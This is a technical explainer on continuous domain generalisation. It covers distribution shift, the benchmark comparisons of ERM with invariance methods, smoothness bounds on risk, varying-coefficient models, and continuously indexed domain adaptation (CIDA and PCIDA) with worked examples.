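# Continuous domain generalisation: how models perform on unseen conditions when data vary smoothly

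## Distribution shift and the ways of preparing for it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it handles in use. It is a common reason why a model scores well in development and badly afterwards, when the new data come from another year, hospital or country. Continuous domain generalisation is one way of preparing for such differences. It applies where numbers (a year, a mean temperature, an angle of rotation) describe each set of conditions and the data change smoothly as those numbers change. A model can then use the numbers for new conditions to help predict outcomes there before anyone has collected data.

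Poverty mapping from satellite images is a typical case. Household surveys are expensive and many countries lack them, so researchers train models on countries with surveys and apply them to countries without. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, measured the resulting loss of accuracy. The correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth was 0.45 for countries absent from the training data, compared with 0.60 when the training data included some images from those countries. A land-use classifier trained on images from before 2013 showed a similar drop on images from 2016 and later. In the region where it did worst, it was right 32.3% of the time, compared with 48.6% for a model whose training data included images from the later period.

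Both comparisons vary the training data and keep the kind of test data fixed. Koh and colleagues prefer this design because comparing a model's accuracy on its training distribution with its accuracy on a new one mixes the effect of the shift with differences in how hard the test data are. For instance, wheat heads are harder to detect in densely planted fields, so a detector may do worse in a country with dense fields even if its developers trained it there.

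Larger models have not removed the problem. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) tested a model pretrained on broad satellite data and then fine-tuned to recognise crops in the United States. Its mean overall accuracy was 0.646 against the American reference map and 0.402 against the reference map farthest from the American data. Some of that drop may reflect harder test data, since the test set also changed. The regions ranked differently on measures that correct for unequal class sizes, which suggests that distance from the United States is only a rough measure of the shift. Pretraining also seems to give little protection. According to *Spatial Generalization of Satellite Image Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), Earth-observation foundation models were no more robust to a change of region on the EarthShift benchmark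 than generic vision models or fully supervised ones.

### Risk, domains and kinds of shift

A domain is one condition under which people collect data, such as one country in one season. Each domain has its own joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. For a model that identifies crops from images, this distribution describes which images occur in the domain and which crops go with them. The training data come from the training distribution, which is usually a mixture of domains, such as American fields over several years. The data the model is used on come from the test distribution, such as that of Kenyan fields next season, and their domain is called the target.

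A loss function ℓ scores the error of a predictor f on one example. The risk of f is its expected loss under a distribution P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

If ℓ is 1 for a wrong crop and 0 for a right one, the risk is the long-run share of misclassified fields. Developers cannot compute the risk because they have only a sample from P. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) instead picks the predictor with the lowest average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). In the crop example, this means pooling the fields from all countries and fitting one model to them. Given enough data, a low average loss implies a low risk under the training distribution, but it does not by itself imply a low risk under a different one.

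A joint distribution factors in two ways, as P(X)P(Y|X) and as P(Y)P(X|Y), and the usual kinds of shift follow from this. In covariate shift, the input distribution P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, give blood cells as an example. The mix of cells differs from patient to patient, but a cell with given chemical attributes is the same type in every patient.

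In label shift the proportions of the labels P(Y) change while the appearance of each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. The European training data of *BELDE* (2026), a land-cover dataset, are on average 35% tree and 2% built-up, whereas one of its test sets from another region is 59% tree and 8% built-up. (Pure label shift would also require that woods look alike in both places, which is doubtful.)

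In conditional shift, P(Y|X) changes between domains. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) cite a sentence about how old people's appearance shows the life they have lived. Some annotators rated it very positive and one rated it very negative. If each annotator is treated as a domain, the same input has different correct labels in different domains.

The type of shift limits what one model can achieve. Under covariate shift, the right function is the same in every domain, and a flexible model with broad training data can in principle learn it. But Muandet and colleagues point out that a model too simple to represent the true relation can only approximate it, and the best approximation depends on which inputs are common. For example, a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve fits another stretch badly. Under conditional shift, no function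 of x alone is right in every domain, however much data the developer pools.

### What the developer knows about the target

The main ways of preparing for a shift differ in what information about the target they require, and when.

| Approach | What the developer knows about the target | In the crop example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete domain generalisation | Nothing | Train on ten countries and use the model unchanged in an eleventh |
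| Domain adaptation | Unlabelled data, or a few labelled ones, before use | Collect images of the new country and refit the model to them |
| Test-time adaptation | Data as they arrive during use | Adjust the model with each new batch of images |
| Continuous domain generalisation | A descriptor: numbers for the domain as a whole | Look up the country's rainfall and temperature and derive a model from them |

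Discrete domain generalisation treats the training domains as unordered categories. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that the developer must then assume that something is invariant across training and test domains, and must guess what it is. The approach is convenient because the same model can be used in every new domain.

Domain adaptation replaces some assumptions about the target with data from it, but someone has to gather that data and repeat the fitting for every new target. Muandet and colleagues considered this a serious drawback in medical diagnosis, where each patient is a new domain and time is short. In crop mapping, the data seem worth gathering. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models trained in one country or region perform substantially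 worse elsewhere without adaptation.

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model while it is in use. A typical method recomputes the averages a network uses to normalise its internal signals, or changes its parameters to make its predictions on the incoming data more confident. This does not require collecting data from the new conditions in advance, but it can also make the model more confident in its mistakes.

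Unlabelled target data provide information about P(X) but not about P(Y|X). They therefore help a model adapt to conditional shift only if the two distributions are linked, so that a change in the inputs indicates a change in the labelling.

*Continuous Domain Generalization* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses descriptors of each domain, such as season and level of development, to generalise to unseen domains. It assumes that P(Y|X) changes smoothly with the descriptor, so a model can learn the pattern of change from the training domains and use the target's descriptor to locate the target within that pattern. For example, a region with moderate development in autumn falls between observed domains such as cities in winter and countryside in summer. Temporal domain generalisation is the special case in which time is the only descriptor. The approach needs no data from the target, but it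 depends on the descriptor being informative and the change being smooth, and neither is guaranteed.

### The origin of domain generalisation

The problem of domain generalisation arose from analysing blood samples with flow cytometry, which measures physical and chemical attributes of individual cells. Before diagnosis, a pathologist has to separate the cells of interest from the rest by hand on a series of scatter plots, and laboratories see dozens of cases a day. In 2011, Blanchard, Lee and Scott asked in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* whether data from past patients, already sorted by experts, could be used to train a classifier for new patients.

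Their predictor takes as inputs the attributes of a cell and the whole unlabelled sample from the same patient. It counts two training examples as similar when both the cells and the patients' samples are similar, so the decision rule adjusts to the patient without retraining. By the standard of the table above, this original version is closer to test-time adaptation than to what people now call domain generalisation. Blanchard and colleagues also identified when using the sample is as good as knowing the patient's true distribution, namely when P(Y|X) is a function of P(X), which is an exact form of the link that unlabelled data need. They trained on 10 patients and tested on 25. The new method misclassified 2.29% of cells, compared with 2.32% for simple pooling of all the patients.

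Two years later, Muandet and colleagues instead looked for features that do not vary across domains. Their algorithm represents the inputs of each domain by a single point, an average in a high-dimensional feature space, and measures how far these points scatter around their centre. For suitable kernels, the scatter is zero only if all the input distributions are identical. The algorithm then seeks a transformation of the data that reduces this scatter while keeping the information relevant to the label. Muandet and colleagues allowed P(Y|X) to be stable or to vary smoothly with P(X). Most later work assumed that P(Y|X) is stable and, as Zhu and colleagues note, sought a classifier that predicts from x alone.

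### What the standard methods try to do

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) sorts the methods that followed into four families: aligning features across domains, simulating the shift by holding out some training domains (meta-learning), augmenting the data, and regularising the solution. Four methods recur as baselines throughout the literature.

DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) trains a second network to recognise the domain from the features, and trains the features to make that recognition fail. If this succeeds, the features have the same distribution in every domain. The method suits covariate shift but is poorly suited to label shift. If trees make up 35% of one region and 59% of another, a feature that identifies trees must be distributed differently in the two, and forcing the distributions to match makes it less able to identify trees.

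Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for features on which the same linear classifier is optimal in every training domain. These features are meant to reflect causes of the label and leave out accidental correlations.

V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) adds to the average risk a penalty on the variance of the risks across the training domains. This penalises a model that does very well in some domains and poorly in others.

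GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the risk of the worst training domain, in practice by giving more weight to domains with larger errors. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives a toy case in which one predictor has an error of 0.3 in every domain and another has an error of 0 in half of the domains and 0.5 in the rest. ERM selects the second predictor because its average error is lower, at 0.25, while GroupDRO selects the first because its worst error is lower.

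### The comparison with ERM

By 2020 dozens of such algorithms existed, but their inventors had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning. In a 2021 study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested ERM and eight other algorithms with the same procedure on seven image datasets. They held out one domain at a time, tried 20 random settings per algorithm, and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total. ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on the held-out domains. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains, did best at 67.2%, while DANN reached 66.4%, IRM 66.0% and GroupDRO 65.5%. ERM also beat the best previously published results on the four datasets where they made that comparison, probably because they used a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning.

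Part of the explanation is how developers choose settings when they have no data from the target domain. On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes between domains, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5% when the researchers tuned both on data from the target domain. When they tuned on the training domains, as a developer would have to, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%, so IRM's advantage depended on having data from the target domain.

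Koh and colleagues found similar results on less artificial data, where CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO generally failed to improve on ERM. The one clear exception was toxic comment detection, where GroupDRO raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 56.0% to 70.0%. However, that group was a minority within the training data, not an unseen domain.

Results on benchmarks of this type changed little in 2025 and 2026. In *Projection Pursuit CPCANet for Domain Generalization*, Chen and Seghouane (2026) report an average of 68.7% for ERM on four image datasets and between 63.9% and 69.5% for fourteen other methods. CPCANet, an earlier method of theirs, scored highest, and a larger network raised its score to 72.8%, a bigger gain than any change of method brought. On movement data from smartphones, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no training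 objective significantly better than ERM overall, and several significantly worse in one of the two test settings. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ERM scored 85.5%, CORAL 86.2% and IRM 83.5%, according to results reprinted in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026). *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports 33.6% for V-REx on the large DomainNet collection and 44.0% for ERM, though the two figures may come from different set-ups.

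Researchers now better understand why ERM is so hard to beat. Zhu and colleagues argue that on the popular image benchmarks a single classifier is optimal in every domain, since a dog has the same label in a photograph as in a sketch. Information about the domain then cannot lower the best achievable risk. It can under conditional shift, which they call posterior drift. Suppose that the most likely label always leads the runner-up by a probability of at least γ, and that two random descriptions of a domain call for different predictions on the same input with probability at least ε. The best predictor that uses the description then has a risk at least γε/2 below that of the best predictor that ignores it. With γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.3, the difference is at least six percentage points, which a pooled model cannot recover through tuning.

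Their results are in the direction the theory predicts, but the size of the effect varies enormously. On PACS with a large pretrained network, adding a verbal description of the image style left accuracy at 98.6%. For product reviews by unseen reviewers, adding other texts by the same reviewer raised average accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%. For the sentiment ratings on which annotators disagree, adding a profile of the annotator raised it from 49.1% to 90.5%, while IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL reached at most 49.1%. A detailed profile may nearly identify an individual annotator, so the modest gain on reviews is probably a safer guide to how much a description of a truly new domain would help.

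## What it means for data to vary smoothly with a descriptor

A description of an unseen domain is useful only if the training data reveal what such descriptions imply. Continuous domain generalisation relies on smoothness for this: domains with similar descriptors should have similar data. Cai and colleagues set up the problem as follows. The developer has N training domains. Domain i comes with a descriptor zᵢ, which is a vector of numbers, and with labelled examples from its distribution P(X, Y | zᵢ). The relation of labels to inputs, P(Y|X, z), varies smoothly with z. For an unseen domain the developer has the descriptor z* and no data, and must find parameters θ(z*) that give a model f a low risk there:

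E[ℓ(f(x; θ(z*)), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P(X, Y | z*).

ERM fits one set of parameters for all domains. Here the developer has to learn a function θ(z), the parameter field, which maps each descriptor z to the parameters of a model suited to the domain it describes. In crop mapping, θ(z) would be the weights of a crop classifier for regions with climate z.

Discrete domain generalisation treats domains as unordered categories, so it ignores how far apart they are. Suppose the training countries have 500, 700 and 900 mm of rain a year and the target has 800 mm. The target is halfway between two of the training countries in rainfall, but it is treated as equally unrelated to all three if the countries are identified only by name. Temporal domain generalisation orders domains, but only along one axis. Cai and colleagues object that climate, economic level, location and urban structure also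 influence the data, and that domains which differ in these ways need not form a sequence. In their illustration, each domain is a combination of rotation, colour shift and occlusion applied to images. An image turned by 30° and slightly covered comes neither before nor after one turned by 10° and heavily covered. They therefore treat a domain as a point in a space with one dimension per factor.

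### How fast the risk can change

A continuous quantity can change arbitrarily fast, so a usable guarantee requires a limit on the rate of change as well as continuity. Setting that limit requires a measure of the distance between two distributions. A common one is the total variation distance, TV(P, Q), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For the two regions with 35% and 59% tree cover, the distance is at least 0.24.

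Suppose that for all descriptors z and z′

TV(P_z, P_z′) ≤ L‖z − z′‖,

where P_z is the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the domain with descriptor z, and L is a constant. Then for any fixed model f and any loss between 0 and 1,

|R_z(f) − R_z′(f)| ≤ L‖z − z′‖.

In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the probability that f is wrong. The probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most their total variation distance, so the risk does too.

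If L = 0.5 and the descriptors of two domains differ by 0.2, a model's risk changes by at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 between them. A model that errs on 12% of cases in the first domain therefore errs on at most 22% in the second. The gap between its risk and that of the best model for the second domain can grow by at most 0.2 from the first domain to the second, because its own risk can rise by 0.1 while the other model's falls by 0.1. When the descriptors differ by 2, the bound is 1, which is no constraint because an error rate always lies between 0 and 1.

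The bound limits how much worse an unchanged model can perform. It does not imply that a model that uses the descriptor will do better, since that also depends on whether the developer can learn the pattern of change from N domains.

Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, uses a more general condition, in which the distance between distributions is at most L‖z − z′‖^α with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is the condition above. As α falls, the condition allows larger changes over small steps: with L = 0.5 and a step of 0.2, the limit is 0.1 for α = 1, 0.22 for α = 0.5 and 0.43 for α = 0.1. When α is close to 0, neighbouring domains may differ almost as much as distant ones, and the descriptor is of little use. Most developers probably do not know L or α for their data. Baranovski did not know them for either of the two real datasets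 in the study, and used the theory only to see which choices it favours.

Total variation can also be large between sets of images that look the same. If every picture in one domain has a mean brightness of exactly 100 and every picture in another has a mean brightness of 101, the distance is 1, although nobody could tell the pictures apart. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. By this measure, the two sets of pictures are close. They assume that the prediction rules of two domains differ by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the domains' distributions of style features, such as background or lighting. A bound on risk then also requires the model's loss to change gradually as the input changes.

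### Why the inputs must vary smoothly too

The bound requires the joint distribution to vary smoothly, whereas Cai and colleagues' assumption concerns only P(Y|X, z). The difference matters because P(X) can jump while the labelling rule stays the same. For example, two domains with descriptor values of 0.50 and 0.51 might each consist of pictures from a wildlife camera, one that works only by day and one that works only by night. A picture of a deer is labelled "deer" in both, so P(Y|X, z) does not change. But if a model is right on every daytime picture and wrong on every night picture, its risk rises from 0 to 1 when the descriptor changes by only 0.01.

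The joint distribution varies smoothly if both the input distribution and the labelling rule do. The total variation distance between two joint distributions is at most the distance between their input distributions plus the average distance between their labelling rules. If the inputs change at a rate of at most 0.2 per unit of z and the labelling at most 0.3, the bound holds with L = 0.5. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2026) derives a similar bound for linear regression on data that drift over time, adding the rate at which the averages of the inputs' squares and products change to a term for the rate at which the true coefficients change.

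A smooth P(Y|X, z) is useful even when P(X) does not vary smoothly, because a jump in P(X) does no harm if the model has learned the right labelling for all inputs, including those that are rare in training. But a model cannot learn to label night pictures from daytime pictures alone, even with a descriptor.

### A line that turns

A small example shows why a descriptor is useful. Points lie uniformly on a circle, and a line through the centre separates the positive points from the negative ones. Each domain has its own line, turned by an angle φ, which is the descriptor.

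If a model's line is off by Δ degrees, it disagrees with the correct line on two opposite wedges, each Δ degrees wide, so the model misclassifies 2Δ/360 = Δ/180 of the points. According to *Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023), the same fraction holds for points on a sphere in any number of dimensions. The total variation distance between two domains whose lines differ by Δ degrees is also exactly Δ/180, so the smoothness condition holds with L = 1/180 per degree. The bound is tight here because a model with the correct line for one domain loses as much accuracy in the other as the bound allows.

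Now let φ be uniformly distributed between 0° and 180°. The best single line is at 90°. It is off by 45° on average, so it mislabels 25% of the points on average. No curve or other shape does better, because this line already gives each point the label it has in most domains. If the developer has the exact lines for φ = 0°, 20°, 40° and so on up to 180°, and uses the nearest one for each domain, the error in φ is at most 10° and averages 5°, so 2.8% of the points are mislabelled on average.

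A developer who has also worked out what φ does can remove the error altogether. The points (x₁, x₂) with a positive label are those for which

−sin φ · x₁ + cos φ · x₂ > 0,

so the parameter field is θ(φ) = (−sin φ, cos φ). Even without this formula, the developer could mix the coefficients of the two neighbouring training lines in proportion to their closeness. For φ = 25° that means three parts of the line at 20° and one part of the line at 40°. The result is within 0.04° of the right angle.

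| Predictor | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single line | 25% | 50% |
| Nearest of the training lines | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| Mixture of the two neighbouring lines | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Line computed from φ and its known effect | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows do well because φ acts in a regular way. If the line turned by an unrelated angle in every domain, knowing the domain's number would not help. The figures also depend on the developer knowing the training lines exactly, which would require very many labelled points.

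The example also shows that P(Y|X, z) can vary smoothly on average over the inputs without varying smoothly at each input. As φ changes, each point keeps its label until the line passes over it, and then the label flips. The share of points that have flipped changes gradually.

Learning theorists have long studied a version of this problem without a descriptor. In *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015), the separating line moves by a small amount δ at every step, and an algorithm must track it from a stream of examples. The paper gives an efficient algorithm whose error rate in d dimensions is at most √(dδ), up to logarithmic factors. The bound grows with δ because older examples go out of date faster when the line moves faster. A learner that knew the angle at each step could correct the old examples for the rotation and keep using them.

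### When one predictor is enough

Suppose instead that the line stays at 90° and the points move, clustering at the top of the circle in one domain and at the bottom in another. This is covariate shift. An invariant predictor, which applies the same rule in every domain, is enough here because the line at 90° makes no errors in any of them. A descriptor can still matter when the model is imperfect. A line that is off by 5° misclassifies 2.8% of uniformly spread points, but it misclassifies all the points in a new domain if they all lie within the two wedges where the line is wrong.

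When the line turns and the points stay where they are, no invariant predictor can be correct in every domain. Its lowest possible error rate depends on the range of the descriptor φ, and is 25% when φ lies between 0° and 180°. If φ covers the full circle, every point is positive in exactly half of the domains, and no function of the inputs alone does better than chance, because the inputs contain no information about which way the line has turned.

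Jiang and colleagues prove a more general result. In their model, each domain has a position c on a scale, and the true classifier's coefficients are a fixed part plus c times a second part. The features that determine the label are independent of c. Every pooled linear classifier then has an average excess risk of at least a constant times the variance of c times the squared size of the second part. Doubling the domains' spread along the scale quadruples this lower bound.

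The result also covers pooled classifiers that receive features of the domain's style as extra inputs, provided these inputs only add to the score. They do not help in the turning-line example because adding φ to a linear classifier as a third input lets the line shift sideways but not rotate. To rotate the line, the descriptor has to change the coefficients of the other inputs.

Chen and Mukherjee (2026) describe the practical danger as negative transfer. When labels relate to inputs differently across domains, pooling the data indiscriminately can give worse results than using the target's own data alone. Fitting a model only to nearby domains can also hurt performance, because it leaves less data. Baranovski's study of US earnings shows both effects. The task was to choose which of five characteristics would best predict the hourly wages of full-time workers in the following year. Sex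 was the best predictor until 1982 and education from 1983 on. With samples of 2,000 workers a year, a rule that used only the latest year adapted first, while one that weighted all past years equally took until 1990. With 100 workers a year or fewer, the latest year alone was too noisy, and using it did three to four times worse than a rule that halves the weight of past results every five years.

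The earnings data also show that a gradual change in the data can suddenly change which model is best. Education's lead was only 0.005 in 1983 and grew to 0.02 by 1990, compared with risks of about 0.28. A developer who was slow to switch therefore lost little at first, as expected from the risk bound.

### The statistical forerunner

Statisticians have used parameters that depend on a descriptor since the early 1990s, under the name of varying-coefficient models. Fan and Zhang, writing in 1999, credit Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu (1991) and Hastie and Tibshirani (1993) with showing the potential of an idea that textbooks had mentioned in passing. In an ordinary linear model each input has a fixed coefficient. In a varying-coefficient model the coefficients are smooth functions of another variable, the effect modifier:

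y = β₀(z) + β₁(z)x₁ + … + βₚ(z)xₚ + noise.

The turning line has this form, with coefficients −sin φ and cos φ. The effect modifier is often time, as in *Application of the varying coefficient model to the behaviour risk factor surveillance*, which follows changes in smoking among groups of Italians.

Bussas, Sawade and colleagues (2017), in *Varying-Coefficient Models for Geospatial Transfer Learning*, explicitly connected varying-coefficient models to new domains. They put a Gaussian process prior on the coefficients, which assumes that nearby places have similar coefficients. The method predicted rents and property prices well, and it forecast seismic hazard in California more accurately than the previous best method. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) notes that some newer models closely resemble varying-coefficient models but compute the coefficients with a neural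 network, which extends the idea to data such as images.

Cai and colleagues' task is harder than fitting a classical varying-coefficient model for two reasons. First, their models are not linear in the inputs and can have a very large number of parameters, all of which may depend on z. Second, all examples from one domain share the same descriptor, whereas in the classical model each observation can have its own value of the effect modifier. With ten thousand images from each of 20 regions, a model has 200,000 examples for learning what crops look like but only 20 rainfall values for learning how the classifier changes with rainfall.

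### New laws, changed sensors and a pandemic

Smoothness is plausible for a slowly warming climate but much less plausible when rules change overnight. Suppose a model predicts whether a bank will approve a mortgage, with the date as its descriptor. On 1 January, a new law raises the minimum deposit from 5% to 10% of the price. If 15% of applicants have deposits between the two, their decisions change overnight, so L must be at least 0.15 per day. Within a week, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

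A different descriptor can fix this. Suppose the affected applicants' deposits are spread evenly between 5% and 10%. If the descriptor is the legal minimum deposit, each percentage point changes the decision for 3% of applicants, a small and steady change. A developer with data from regions with different minimum deposits could learn this pattern before the law took effect. This does not work for a law that bans something outright, because its descriptor can only be 0 or 1. The developer then needs training data from places where the ban is already in force.

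Changing a sensor has a similar effect. If a new camera produces sharper or bluer images, P(X) jumps although the landscape is the same. If a thermometer switches from Fahrenheit to Celsius, P(Y|X) jumps too, because the same reading now means a different temperature. Changes to survey questions cause the same problem. The US earnings survey began recording degrees instead of years of schooling in 1992 and changed its question on race in 2003. Baranovski merged the answers into coarser groups that are comparable across the years, which removes these jumps but loses some detail. The data still have breaks from a questionnaire redesign in 2014 and a new processing system in 2019.

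The hardest of these cases is an event with no precedent in the training data. Baranovski also examined delays of US flights from 2010 to 2025, again choosing between five predictors. The hour of departure was the best predictor in 137 of 186 months. Other predictors took the lead in 21 spells, of which 18 lasted one or two months and the longest lasted 15 months, spanning the pandemic in 2020 and 2021. Time is a poor descriptor for such data, and Baranovski compares the drift to a case with α near 0. The season is little better, since a predictor that displaced the hour of departure in one month was the best again in the same month of the next year only 12% of the time.

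Between April 2020 and February 2021 the data contain 170,000 to 370,000 flights a month, compared with 400,000 to 650,000 in other months. The number of flights may therefore be a better descriptor for the pandemic, but it would turn the sudden jump into a long step away from everything in the training data, and the risk bound is weakest for long steps.

The form of a descriptor can matter as much as its content. If months are numbered 1 to 12, December and January are eleven units apart, even though their weather is similar. Baranovski's theory instead places the time of year on a circle, giving month t the coordinates cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12), so that neighbouring months are always the same distance apart. Whether data vary smoothly therefore depends on both the data and the descriptor. Developers can partly check this by training a model on each domain, testing it on all the others,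 and seeing whether the loss of accuracy grows with the distance between the descriptors.

### Are photographs and sketches points on a continuum?

Many benchmarks for domain generalisation have only categories, such as photo, cartoon and sketch, and no numerical descriptors. Cai and colleagues regard these categories as sparse samples from a continuum. This view is somewhat plausible, since an artist or an image filter can turn a photograph into a sketch gradually, by removing first the colour, then the texture, and finally everything but the outlines.

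A continuum that exists in principle may still be useless for prediction. Nobody has measured where a cartoon lies on it, and with only three or four domains we cannot tell a smooth change from an abrupt one. The steps between domains are also very large. Checking whether an image contains colour is enough to separate most photographs from pencil sketches, so the total variation distance between the two is close to 1 and the risk bound is vacuous.

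*Tree-Structured Modelling of Varying Coefficients* (2017) explains that in varying-coefficient models, coefficients usually vary smoothly with a continuous effect modifier, while a categorical one gives step functions with a separate value for each category. If image style is treated as a category, the values for photographs and cartoons can't be used to predict the value for sketches. To predict it, a developer would need to describe each style with numbers and have enough styles to learn from.

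Even then the gain would probably be small, because the labelling rule hardly changes with the style and Zhu and colleagues found that describing the style did not raise accuracy on such images. The idea of a continuum is more useful when the labelling rule changes and someone has measured the factors behind the change, as with rents that depend on location.

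## Learning features that stay the same across a continuous range

When the labelling rule is the same in every domain, one predictor can work for all of them, and the descriptor is useful mainly during training. A developer can use it to identify which features of the data change from domain to domain and train a model to ignore them. DANN and IRM do this for domains treated as unordered categories. Since 2020 researchers have developed counterparts for continuous descriptors such as age, angle or time. Some align the distribution of the features, as DANN does, and others search for a stable relation between features and label, as IRM does.

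### A discriminator that estimates the descriptor

Wang, He and Katabi (2020), in *Continuously Indexed Domain Adaptation*, extended DANN to continuous descriptors, which they call domain indices. Their method, CIDA, uses labelled examples from source domains and unlabelled examples from target domains, with a descriptor z for each. It trains three networks together. The encoder turns an input x and its descriptor into a code e. The predictor F predicts the label from the code. The discriminator D estimates the descriptor from the code. The objective is

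min over encoder and F, max over D: E_source[ℓ(F(e), y)] − λ E_all[(D(e) − z)²].

The first term is the prediction error on the source examples, the only ones with labels. The second is the discriminator's squared error on all examples. Training adjusts D to reduce this squared error and the encoder to increase it, while λ sets how much weight this increase gets relative to accurate prediction. If D can do no better after training than guess the average descriptor, the codes contain little information about the domain. A predictor fitted to source codes may then work on target codes.

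DANN's discriminator classifies domains, so it penalises all mistakes equally. Suppose an encoding leaves two rotation angles equally likely. A classifier is then wrong half the time, whether the angles are 1° or 90° apart. CIDA's discriminator predicts the angle itself, and its lowest possible mean squared error is 0.25 in the first case and 2,025 in the second. CIDA's encoder therefore gains much more from making distant domains look alike than from mixing up neighbouring ones.

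### Equal means with unequal variances

For a fixed encoder, the discriminator's best estimate is the mean descriptor of all examples with the same code, and its remaining error is the variance of the descriptor around that mean. The total variance of z splits into two parts:

Var(z) = E[Var(z|e)] + Var(E[z|e]).

The encoder maximises the first part, which is largest when the second is zero. Wang and colleagues prove that this optimum is reached when every code has the same mean descriptor. But equal means do not imply that the code is independent of the descriptor.

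Suppose z is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The encoder gives one code to all examples with z = −1 or z = 1, and another to those with z = 0. The mean of z is 0 for both codes, so the discriminator always predicts 0. Its squared error is 2/3, which is the total variance of z and the largest value the encoder can achieve. The alignment is therefore perfect by this criterion, even though the second code occurs only when z = 0.

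The variances are different, however: 1 for the first code and 0 for the second. The probabilistic version, PCIDA, uses this difference. Its discriminator outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each code, and its loss is

(μ − z)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ².

If the codes are independent of z, the best discriminator has a loss of 0.30 in this example. With the flawed encoder, the discriminator can output a variance approaching 0 for the second code, so its loss falls without limit. The encoder's objective can therefore be improved by mixing the domains properly. At PCIDA's optimum, the mean and the variance are both the same for every code.

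Codes with the same mean and variance can still have different distributions. For example, a code with z = −1 or 1, each half the time, has the same mean and variance as a code with z = 0 three quarters of the time and z = −2 or 2, equally often, the rest of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest richer discriminators, such as a mixture of Gaussians, to match further properties of the distribution.

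They also argue that alignment loses no information about the label if the label is independent of the descriptor. Their proof uses an encoder that outputs the probability of each label, and assumes this output is independent of the domain, which need not be true. If one domain has sharp pictures and another has blurred ones, the probabilities are near 0 or 1 for the sharp pictures and closer to one half for the blurred ones, so they depend on the domain even when both domains contain the same mix of labels. The result therefore requires the domains to be about equally easy.

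### Rotated digits and sleeping patients

The 2020 experiments used handwritten digits rotated by 0° to 45° as source images and digits rotated by 45° to 360° as unlabelled target images.

| Method | Average target accuracy | Accuracy in the worst 45° range |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 48.1% | 29.8% |
| DANN | 56.3% | 42.2% |
| CUA (adapts to one range after another) | 61.5% | 45.1% |
| CIDA | 85.7% | 56.7% |
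| PCIDA | 87.1% | 80.0% |

PCIDA's average accuracy is only slightly higher than CIDA's, but it varies far less between angles. CIDA scored 96.2% on digits turned by 270° to 315° and 56.7% on those turned by 90° to 135°. The high averages are probably also partly due to the network, because its encoder included a component that uses the image and the angle to rotate the image, so it could learn to turn digits upright. Wang and colleagues report that all methods had the same architecture and received the angle, which makes the comparison fairer. However, few real shifts can be undone as easily as a rotation.

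The medical results were much more modest. The task was to predict a person's sleep stage from 30 seconds of breathing signals, with age as the descriptor. For extrapolation, the source contained only the younger people in a study, such as those aged 44 to 52 in SHHS, and the target contained the older ones. For interpolation, the source contained the youngest and oldest people, and the target contained those in between.

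| Study | Extrapolation: no adaptation → PCIDA | Interpolation: no adaptation → PCIDA |
|---|---|---|
| SHHS | 77.4% → 80.6% | 82.4% → 83.7% |
| MESA | 80.1% → 82.5% | 83.5% → 84.7% |
| SOF | 74.7% → 76.7% | 71.8% → 73.6% |

The gains were larger in extrapolation than in interpolation in all three studies, though only slightly in SOF. In interpolation, a pooled model already learns from people on both sides of the missing ages, which leaves less to improve. Plain CIDA gained nothing in interpolation, and DANN did slightly worse than no adaptation in all three extrapolation tasks. PCIDA's advantage was clearest when the source was SOF, whose participants were 72 to 90 years old, and the target was another study with a wider age range. From SOF to MESA, accuracy was 74.0% without adaptation, 74.8% with CIDA and 80.0% with PCIDA.

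Wang and colleagues also improved accuracy in SHHS by supplementing age with ten more descriptors, including resting heart rate, gender, pain and emotional well-being. In the extrapolation task, CIDA's accuracy rose from 79.8% to 82.6% and PCIDA's from 80.6% to 82.6%. The model without adaptation also received the extra descriptors but improved only from 77.4% to 77.7%, so most of CIDA's gain came from how it used them in training.

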